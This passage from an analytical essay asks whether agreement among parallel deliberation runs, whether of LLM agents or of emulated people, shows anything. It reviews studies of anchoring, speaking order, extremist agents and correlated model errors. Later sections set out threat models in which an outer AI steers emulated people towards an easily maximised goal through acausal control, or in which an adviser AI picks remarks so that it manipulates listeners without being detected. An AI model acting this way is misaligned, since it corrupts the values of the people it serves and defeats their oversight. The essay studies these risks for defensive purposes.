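Suppose all the agents have the same b and β. The pulls between neighbours cancel out when you average over the group, so in each round the average moves a fraction β of the remaining distance to b. Pokharel and Dantu's average estimate of β for Llama was 0.34, which would leave only about 13% of the distance after five rounds. If b is 0.9, a group that starts with an average of 0.2 ends at 0.81, and one that starts at 0.6 ends at 0.86. Two isolated runs that began far apart would therefore nearly agree, even if 0.9 were badly wrong.

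The evidence for anchors is thin. Pokharel and Dantu fitted their model to two repeats of a problem and used it to predict the third. The anchor clearly improved the predictions only for Llama, and they describe the effect as close to a single-model phenomenon. They inferred the anchors from the agents' answers, without looking for them inside the language models. Groups of Llama agents moved the most but favoured the right diagnosis in only 43% of runs, compared with 57% for the other two models.

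Estimates can justifiably move outside their starting range. If two doctors begin at even odds and each reaches a probability of 0.6 from a different test, pooling the tests should take both to about 0.69. But Pokharel and Dantu's agents all worked from the same symptoms, so new evidence about the patient can't explain their growing confidence.

### Who speaks first

In 2025, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, asked models to decide who was to blame in 1,000 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum. They chose the ones that had divided human commenters most. In one format, two models gave their verdicts at the same time, read each other's reasons and could then change their minds. How often they did so depended heavily on the model:

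| Model | Dilemmas in which it changed its first verdict |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6% to 3.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.2% to 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.3% to 41.2% |

The ranges reflect different partners. When the models took turns, GPT-4.1 was the most likely to follow the others, although these results make it look resistant to changing its verdict. When Claude went first, the two agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time, compared with only about 40% when GPT-4.1 went first. Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimated that each earlier instance of a verdict in the same round multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of giving that verdict by about nine and Gemini's by about five, but hardly affected Claude's.

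Parallel runs that all used the same speaking order could all reach the first speaker's verdict because of that order, and nobody would notice unless some runs used a different one. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment only once, so their results don't show how often the same dilemma would get a different verdict if repeated.

Order can also matter when a model only reads a debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) tested open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families as judges. In one test, Gemma's accuracy rose from 77% to 95% when the argument for the true statement came first and fell to 29% when it came second. But *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) found no significant effect of speaking order on confidence or consensus when personas debated moral questions, particularly with GPT-4o. The effect therefore seems to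 depend on the model and the format, so a designer would have to test for it each time.

### A few agents that never change their minds

One way to capture a discussion might be to refuse to change one's mind. In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (October 2026), Chen, Xie and colleagues put agents with fixed, extreme opinions into simulated societies of 104 agents. In an election scenario with five extremists, average opinion moved towards them by 2.8 to 2.9 points on seven-point scales with GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.6 Plus, nearly all of it in the first round. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents moved 2.5 points in the first round but then mostly moved back, ending 0.9 points from where they had started.

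These shifts are measured from the agents' opinions before any discussion, though, not against a discussion without extremists. In a financial-crisis scenario with DeepSeek, opinion moved by 2.80 points with one extremist and 2.83 with ten. One extremist may be enough to cause the shift, or the story about failing banks may have alarmed the agents without any extremists. Either would explain why adding nine more made so little difference.

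Chen and colleagues did include a control without extremists, in a game where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. GPT-5.5 agents cooperated 95% of the time in the control and 83% of the time with extremists present. If there were five extremists, as in the study's usual set-up, their own refusals to cooperate would explain less than five percentage points of that fall, so the other agents must have cooperated less too.

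In Wan and colleagues' experiments, a single agent with false information could mislead a group. GPT-4.1 recognised every false story when it could read the whole news article, but in one test 59% of the groups' final answers still contained the misinformation.

### Seeds, personas and models

Different language models often make the same mistakes, which limits how independent runs become when each uses a different model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

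*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) reported that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of the questions, compared with 91% for the best single model. For 98% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, May 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The nine models had an effective number of votes of about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, and when they were unanimous they were right 91% of the time. Kohli estimated that similar panels of people had an effective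 number of 4.0 to 5.8.

Some of the models' shared mistakes may just be different readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on questions where at least 80% of the people agreed, the effective number of independent models was only 2.7. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (March 2026) reports a similar result on a technical task, where five models were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones.

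Using one model several times is worse. *Social Chain of Thought* (Coburn, Sanner and Silver, August 2026) studied groups of simulated medical specialists using models from the Qwen, Gemma, GPT and Claude families. It measured how strongly errors were correlated when the same model answered again, answered at a different temperature (a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words), or played a different specialist. The table compares these figures with Kohli's.

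| What changes between answers | Correlation of errors | Highest possible effective number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only chance | 0.690 | 1.4 | Coburn and colleagues |
| Temperature | 0.677 | 1.5 | Coburn and colleagues |
| Persona | 0.648 | 1.5 | Coburn and colleagues |
| Model | 0.391 | 2.6 | Kohli |

The last row comes from a different task, so the exact gap means little. Still, it is plausible that changing the model gives the most independence, changing the persona gives a little, and changing the random seed or temperature gives almost none.

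Choosing models from different companies isn't a reliable fix. In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same company had correlations of about 0.44, only slightly above the average of 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking all the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

Mixing models may also help a discussion less than it first appears. In a study by Wan and colleagues, a group of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 60% of the critical facts about news issues, while a group of three GPT versions kept 36%. But Gemini-only groups kept 65% and Qwen-only groups kept 72%, so the mixed group may have done better than the GPT group mainly because it had better members.

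Moral conclusions are usually longer than a multiple-choice answer, which makes their similarity harder to measure. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that 25 models often gave very similar answers to open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026) that this similarity was judged against answers to unrelated requests, and any two answers to the same request will have something in common. Some similarity remained after they allowed for this, and they could increase the variety by changing the prompt. Comparisons of long conclusions from parallel runs will need the same correction, or two essays on animal suffering will seem to agree because they share a topic.

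### Which results might apply to emulated people

Some of these failures probably come from copying rather than from anything special about language models. A model repeats its errors when run with a new seed, and copies of one person probably would too. The copies would also share convictions that they hadn't stated at the start, which could lead isolated runs to the same conclusion. Human groups also follow early choices, so there is no reason to expect that emulated people wouldn't.

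Other failures may be specific to language models. An emulated farmer wouldn't have to guess what a farmer values. Emulated people would also be less likely to forget within three rounds why they had disagreed, and would have their own reasons to hold out. GPT-4.1 tended to keep its position in one format and follow others in another, which looks like a quirk of that product, and companies have since replaced many of the models in these studies.

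Hashemi and colleagues found that models with higher scores on a general test of ability followed the crowd less. If emulated people are similar, an accidental early lead would be less likely to decide a run whose members are wiser. But better models seem to worsen the problem of shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them, just as the more reliable programs shared more of their faults.

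## How one influence on every run defeats the comparison

Comparing runs reveals only what differs between them. An influence that moves every run by the same amount cancels out of the comparison, so whole societies of language-model agents could shift their values and still look alike. Adding runs makes their average more precise but doesn't show how much of it comes from the influence and how much from what the starting people would conclude after honest reflection.

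Some influences pull every run towards the same point instead of shifting them all by the same amount. The scores then bunch together, which can be detected, and unanimity can be a warning when runs free of the influence would often disagree. But people hoping for agreement will probably take the bunching as a good sign.

A shared influence can enter in at least five places, and none of them requires a manipulator.

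| Where it enters | Without a manipulator | With a manipulator |
|---|---|---|
| The person or culture copied | Every copy has the same blind spot | Someone picks a founder who already agrees with them |
| The simulator or predictor | A fault makes everybody slightly too trusting | An AI steers people towards a goal it can easily meet |
| Reference material and advisers | The library has nothing on some subject | An adviser chooses its remarks to lead people to one view |
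| A persuasive wrong argument | Every run finds it unaided | Someone plants it early |
| Selecting and reading the results | A reader looks for faults only in surprising answers | Someone throws away the runs they dislike |

### What every copy brings along

In a discussion of a system built from many short-lived copies of one person, called Som, a critic imagined one copy having a false philosophical insight and passing it on to the others. If this happened by chance, averaging over different random seeds could remove the error. But Som might be prone to certain bad arguments, either by nature or because living as a short-lived copy is so strange, and then averaging would only confirm the mistake.

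Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, worked out the mathematics of a similar problem for programs that learn from examples. Suppose one gets a particular case wrong 30% of the time. If the cause is its random seed, ten programs with fresh seeds will all be wrong about six times in a million. If the cause is unrepresentative examples that all ten share, they will all be wrong 30% of the time, and so would a thousand. Cohen and colleagues warn that running many programs in the second case gives "false security". The founders' upbringing is like the shared examples, because it stays the same when the mood or the order of topics changes.

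Emulated people from very different cultures would still have their situation in common. One commenter on Christiano's scheme asked what would happen if people's real values were largely selfish. The emulated people might eventually realise this and direct the AI to care about them instead of the biological humans outside. Emulated monks, traders and nomads would all have an interest in doing so.

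### The AI outside the runs

In Christiano's scheme, the AI tries to maximise a number that the emulated people define. In the 2012 discussion, Wei Dai worried that the AI might use what he called acausal control to get them to choose a definition that was easy to maximise. This kind of control works through prediction, without any signal from the AI. The emulated people have enough computing power to simulate the AI before they choose. If they discovered that it would cooperate when given an easy goal and cause a disaster when given a demanding one, they might choose the easy goal. On further thought, Dai considered this a pretty strong argument against indirect normativity, whatever the emulated people were supposed to output.

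Parallel runs don't protect against this, because the people in each run could simulate the same AI and discover the same threat without any contact between runs.

Vladimir Nesov, another participant, replied that the outer AI doesn't control the inner program if the inner program doesn't listen to it. He compared this to a reversed AI box. An AI box is a sealed computer meant to stop an AI from influencing the world, but here the people inside have to keep the AI out. He said the inner program should take no input and output its result blindly. Simulating the outer AI inside would be dangerous, but no more so than running any other unsafe AI there, so he saw no additional problem. He also stressed that the AI is supposed to control the number, since raising it is the goal, but shouldn't control the people while they decide what the number means.

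Christiano expected the people inside to let the AI in once they were powerful enough, because they would control it by watching it reason about them and rewarding it accordingly. Nesov's rule seems right for the early years at least. After that, the people in each run have to judge when they are ready to let the AI in, and if they are all overconfident in the same way, it will get into every run.

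Keeping the AI out of the runs also doesn't ensure that it predicts them correctly, which matters because the scheme lets it reason about their conclusions without running them. One critic imagined replacing the brain scan with a cryptographic hash, a short code from which nobody can recover the original in practice, and telling the AI to find the scan by trying every possibility. The goal would be formally the same, but the AI couldn't work out from it that the person would condemn torture. Christiano answered that the AI could borrow the models that humans use to predict one another, or ask people. That would probably be enough to predict the person's view of torture. On harder questions, though, the AI would be predicting every run from one general model of people, so a mistake in that model would affect all its predictions.

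*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* describes a stranger problem with prediction that does need a manipulator. The Solomonoff prior is a way to predict data by considering every program that could have produced it and giving shorter programs more weight. Some of those programs would simulate whole universes with inhabitants. If the inhabitants wanted us to act in certain ways, they would have an incentive to alter their simulation to change our predictions. A similar worry might apply to Christiano's virtual person, which is the simplest system that fits the data from a real brain. No real computer can carry out the full calculation, and I don't know how much of the argument would apply to a predictor we could build.

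### Advisers in the room

Christiano later preferred to rely on real people, whom an AI would keep safe while they worked out what they wanted. In his view, the most important complication was that the AI would no longer be isolated from these people. They would depend on it for protection and comfort, and would have to trust it not to interfere with their thinking.

As a tentative remedy, he suggested asking people, every hour or so, how much of their values they had lost by becoming who they now were. Each answer becomes a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means no loss. The AI's final mark is the product of all these scores and the people's eventual verdict. A single score near 0 brings the final mark close to 0, so the AI can't gain by corrupting people and then collecting their praise.

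This works only if people notice the corruption. If they lose 0.01% of their values each hour and never notice, they will have about 37% left after 10,000 hours (a little over a year), and every score will still be 1. Christiano accepted that whoever gives the scores would need to understand anything relevant that the AI understood.

Dai was thinking of corruption that would be very hard to notice. An attacker could have an AI imitate an ordinary conversation about philosophy while choosing its words to lead the listener to a particular conclusion. Christiano described a simple version, in which the AI generates several things a person might naturally say and picks the one that moves the listener furthest toward that conclusion.

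Suppose each natural remark moves the listener's view up or down at random, with a standard deviation of one point. After 100 honest remarks, the view will typically have moved about 10 points. An AI that always picks, from five such remarks, the one that moves the listener furthest in its preferred direction gains about 1.16 points each time, although a person might have made any of those remarks. If the same AI advises every run, the runs will end about 116 points from where they started after 100 remarks, with a standard deviation between them of only 6.7 points. Honest runs would have a standard deviation of 10, so the manipulated runs would agree more closely and look more successful.

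Christiano thought that a defender with an equally capable AI could detect this. It takes about as much skill to recognise a manipulative remark as to produce one, and after several remarks the defender would notice that they all favoured the same conclusion. But good arguments for a true conclusion would show the same pattern. The defender doesn't see the remarks that the attacker discarded, so may be unable to distinguish manipulation from good arguments.

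Filtering conversations could create another shared influence. Dai considered an AI that flags a person's change of mind if its model of that person didn't predict it. People would soon learn which new ideas got them blocked, and moral progress would depend more on what the filters predicted than on what anyone thought. Christiano said he had a different approach in mind, and would rather examine a message's effects than judge whether its sender had been compromised. But if every run used the same filter, even one built with good intentions could stop them all from reaching the same unfamiliar truth.

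Using advisers from different companies may not solve the problem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 forecasting questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. This figure exaggerates how alike the models are, because their errors on each question are calculated by subtracting the same outcome. Two forecasters who guessed independently, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, would have errors correlated at 0.8 if half of the events happened. Stronger evidence of similarity is that all three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7, 12 and 14 percentage points on average. Someone who consulted all three would have seen them agree and would not have detected this shared bias.

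People don't always follow their advisers. Spiro looked for signs that human forecasters had moved towards the models' views after ChatGPT appeared, and found none after accounting for everyone moving towards the truth. But the forecasters were skilled, and the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated.

Checking the reference material by reading it may not be enough to make it safe. In experiments on subliminal learning, one language model is told to be obsessed with cats and then writes lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes starts to favour cats too. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning (2026)* reports that related traits can also spread this way. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact (2026)* instead attributes the effect to one training method. An emulated person who reads a list of numbers isn't training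 on it as a model does. The effect matters more for simulators trained on another model's output, since several of them could inherit a trait that nobody could find in the text.

### Arguments that every run finds

Runs that never exchange messages can still all adopt the same wrong argument if each can discover it independently. Suppose each run has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of discovering a seductive fallacy, and always adopts it when it does. After a century, about one run in ten will have adopted it, and those runs will look like outliers. After 10,000 years, the chance that a given run has missed it is about 1 in 22,000. Neither isolating the runs nor ensuring they are honest changes these odds. The best protection may be to examine the runs while some of them are still young.

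### Choosing and reading the results

The people outside can also make honest runs agree by checking them selectively. If they investigate only the runs that reach surprising conclusions, they will find faults in some and discard those. The runs that reach the expected conclusion may have just as many faults, but they stay in the comparison because nobody checked them.

Physicists have had this problem with measurements. *Blind Analyses*, a set of lecture slides, points out that successive measurements of the speed of light tended to agree with earlier ones. This could happen without cheating, because physicists keep searching for errors while a result looks wrong and publish once it looks right.

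An AI judge could have a similar effect. Kim and colleagues used one language model's answers to grade other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It also underrated more accurate models, because it gave them no credit for correctly answering questions it had got wrong. A judge like this would favour runs that shared its mistakes over a run that had avoided them.

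### Two blocks of five runs

One way to look for a shared influence is to remove it from some runs. Suppose ten runs score a policy from 0 to 10. Five, chosen at random, use reference work A, and the other five use B.

| | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with A | 8, 8, 9, 8, 9 | 8.4 | 0.55 |
| Runs with B | 3, 6, 4, 7, 5 | 5.0 | 1.58 |

The means differ by 3.4 points, and every run with A scored higher than every run with B. Of the 252 ways to divide ten runs into two labelled groups of five, only two separate the scores this completely. If the reference works made no difference, such a complete separation would appear about once in 126 attempts, so the choice of reference work almost certainly matters.

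The difference in spread is weaker evidence. The variance is about eight times as large with B as with A, but each block has only five runs. If the scores followed a bell curve, chance alone would produce a ratio at least this large about 6% of the time. Scores close to 10 also have less room to vary. If the difference is real, most readers may find something in A that settles the question but have to work it out themselves with B.

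The scores don't show which reference work is misleading, because the same 3.4-point gap could arise in several ways. A might be propaganda that raises every score by 3.4 points. Or A might accurately report that the policy prevented a famine, which the editors of B left out. Both could also be misleading, with A adding 1.7 points and B taking away 1.7.

A third block with neither work would help a little. If its mean was about 5, you would know that A was moving people and B was not. You still wouldn't know whether A was misleading them, because good evidence moves people too. To find that out, somebody has to check what A claims about the famine.

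Now suppose all ten runs also had the same AI adviser, which raised every score by 2 points. Without it, the means would have been 6.4 and 3.0, but the gap would still have been 3.4 and the standard deviations 0.55 and 1.58. If the AI adopts any policy with a mean score of at least 5, the adviser has changed the decision whether the AI relies only on the runs with B, where the mean falls from 5.0 to 3.0 without the adviser, or averages all ten, where it falls from 6.7 to 4.7.

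To find the adviser's effect, the people outside would also have to withhold the adviser from some runs. Researchers could likewise learn from the kibbutz debt crisis only because it had spared some kibbutzim. With ten suspected influences, the people outside wouldn't need to try all 1,024 combinations. They could give each run a random half of the ten and compare the runs that had a given influence with those that didn't. This would miss some effects that depend on a particular combination, and it wouldn't test for influences that nobody thought to list.

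### How well the remedies work

Under Schupbach's test in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, a new kind of run adds something if it could rule out a rival explanation of the agreement, even if it is otherwise similar to the other runs. His main example is the botanist Robert Brown, who in 1827 saw pollen grains jiggling in water. Brown tried pollen from other plants, which ruled out the peculiar shape of the first grains as the cause. He then tried powdered minerals, which ruled out a life force. Testing more kinds of pollen would have done little to rule out that second explanation.

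By this standard, varying the starting culture can rule out a culture as the explanation for why the runs agree, but it can't rule out human psychology or the experience of being emulated, which all the runs share. After the first few cultures, adding another hundred does little to strengthen the test.

There is some encouraging evidence for using separately built simulators. In *Preserving Disagreement*, Sela (2026) had small language models debate and rank three housing policies from several value perspectives. When one model played every part, public housing won 23 of 25 deliberations. When different models played the parts, public housing won 12 of 35, rent control won 15, deregulation won 3, and 5 were ties. Someone who had repeated the deliberation with only the first model would have seen near-unanimity that came mostly from that model.

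In Sela's other scenario, about child welfare, an intensive family support programme won all 25 deliberations run with one model and 32 of the 35 run with several. That option offered families more help than the alternatives, so it may have been the best, but the models could also share a preference for it. Changing the simulator can expose one model's preference but not a preference that all the models share.

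It can also be hard to know whether two simulators are separate. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

The most direct way to test a suspected source is to withhold it from some runs, and biologists have used this kind of test successfully. Early electron microscope pictures of bacteria showed bag-shaped structures called mesosomes. Schupbach recounts that the mesosomes appeared or not depending on how researchers had prepared the sample, which showed that the preparation was creating them. The researchers could draw that conclusion because they were confident that the bacteria were the same. Disagreement between deliberations is harder to interpret, because two groups of people with different libraries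 may have good reasons to disagree.

A less drastic version is to split the source material between the runs. Cohen and colleagues point out that two programs trained on separate halves of the data can be less likely to fail together than two copies of one program trained on all of it. Splitting a library between deliberations would work much better against bad books than against missing ones. If one book is dangerously persuasive, only the runs that receive it will go wrong, and they will stand out. But if the library has no book about fish, every run will lack one, however the library is divided.

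Questions with known answers are the only remedy here that can reveal an influence on every run, because they allow the runs to be checked against something outside them. But moral questions with known answers tend to be too easy. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* describes a partial substitute for testing AI advisers, which checks whether they move people's opinions in the same direction as deliberative polls did. This would catch an adviser that pushed people somewhere they wouldn't have gone after a balanced discussion. But a poll doesn't establish the right answer, and a good adviser might sometimes improve on its result. The test also needs a steady supply of new polls and volunteers.

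Reading the statistics before the arguments, as in Dai's plan to store the output unread, protects the reader more than the runs. It resembles blind analysis in physics, in which a computer alters the data so that scientists don't know their results until they have nearly finished the analysis (Stanford News, 2015). *Blind Analyses* gives an example. William Fairbank's group had reported particles with a third of an electron's charge, and the physicist Luis Alvarez suggested adding unknown random numbers to the measurements and subtracting them only at the end. When the group tried this on new data, the fractional charges disappeared.

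People outside the deliberations could decide which runs to exclude before seeing which conclusion each cluster of runs had reached, so they couldn't favour the conclusion they liked. But if every run had the same bias, the statistics would have it too.

Deciding in advance what would count as a warning prevents another kind of self-deception. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture (2026)* shows that whether AI models seem to agree too much can depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose eight of ten runs agree on a yes-or-no question. Agreement at least this strong would happen about 11% of the time if honest runs answered at random, but about 68% of the time if each had an 80% chance of being right. Someone who already likes the answer can choose the second baseline after seeing the result, making the agreement look normal.

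Checking for too many warning signs is also a mistake. If the people outside check ten unrelated patterns, each of which appears by chance 5% of the time, they will find at least one about 40% of the time even if nothing is wrong. They might then dismiss a real warning as another false alarm. It would be better for them to choose a few patterns before the first run finishes and write down what they will do about each.

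### Variety and fidelity

Most of these remedies make the runs more varied, which is a drawback when the aim is to learn what particular people would value. Suppose ten copies of one person share an error that is typically 2 points in size, and each copy also has its own error of about 1 point. Their average score will typically be off by √(2² + 1²/10), or about 2.0 points. Now suppose the copies are replaced with ten people from different cultures. The shared error falls to 1 point, but the individual differences rise to 3 points, mostly because these people value different things. Their average is typically off by √(1² + 3²/10), or about 1.4 points, so the variety seems to have helped.

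But this calculation assumes that the ten people's values are centred on the original person's. If their centre is more than about 1.5 points away, the copies are the better guide. Nobody can measure that distance directly, because the purpose of the runs is to discover the original person's considered values.

Variety also makes shared influences harder to test for. If the differences between individuals are three times as large, you need nine times as many runs to detect the same gap between two blocks. A checker who adds ten more cultures to rule out a common upbringing may no longer be able to tell whether reference work A affects the results.

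In the later version of his scheme, Christiano wanted the people involved to be as similar as possible to those who would really exist, ideally indistinguishable from them. He worried that very alien humans might behave strangely and would be hard for an AI to predict. More varied runs could therefore weaken the influence of one upbringing but make the predictor's mistakes larger.

If varied runs are weighted by how faithful they seem, the judge that scores them becomes a shared influence on every run, and it acts after all the precautions about seeds and isolation. Sela tried something like this by having a stronger model score how well each participant's reasoning reflected its assigned values. Weighting by these scores changed the winning option in 19 of the 35 housing deliberations. The participants who reasoned most faithfully happened to favour deregulation, probably because of which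 small models were playing them. Agreement became slightly stronger on housing and slightly weaker on child welfare.

A reasonable compromise is to take the answer from copies of the people whose values matter and use the more varied runs only to check it. Suppose every copy accepts animal suffering for human convenience, and participants in nearly all the other runs reject it. The original people may have a blind spot, or they may really value animals less than others do. The comparison can't determine which, but the people outside can use it to decide which arguments to show the original people first.
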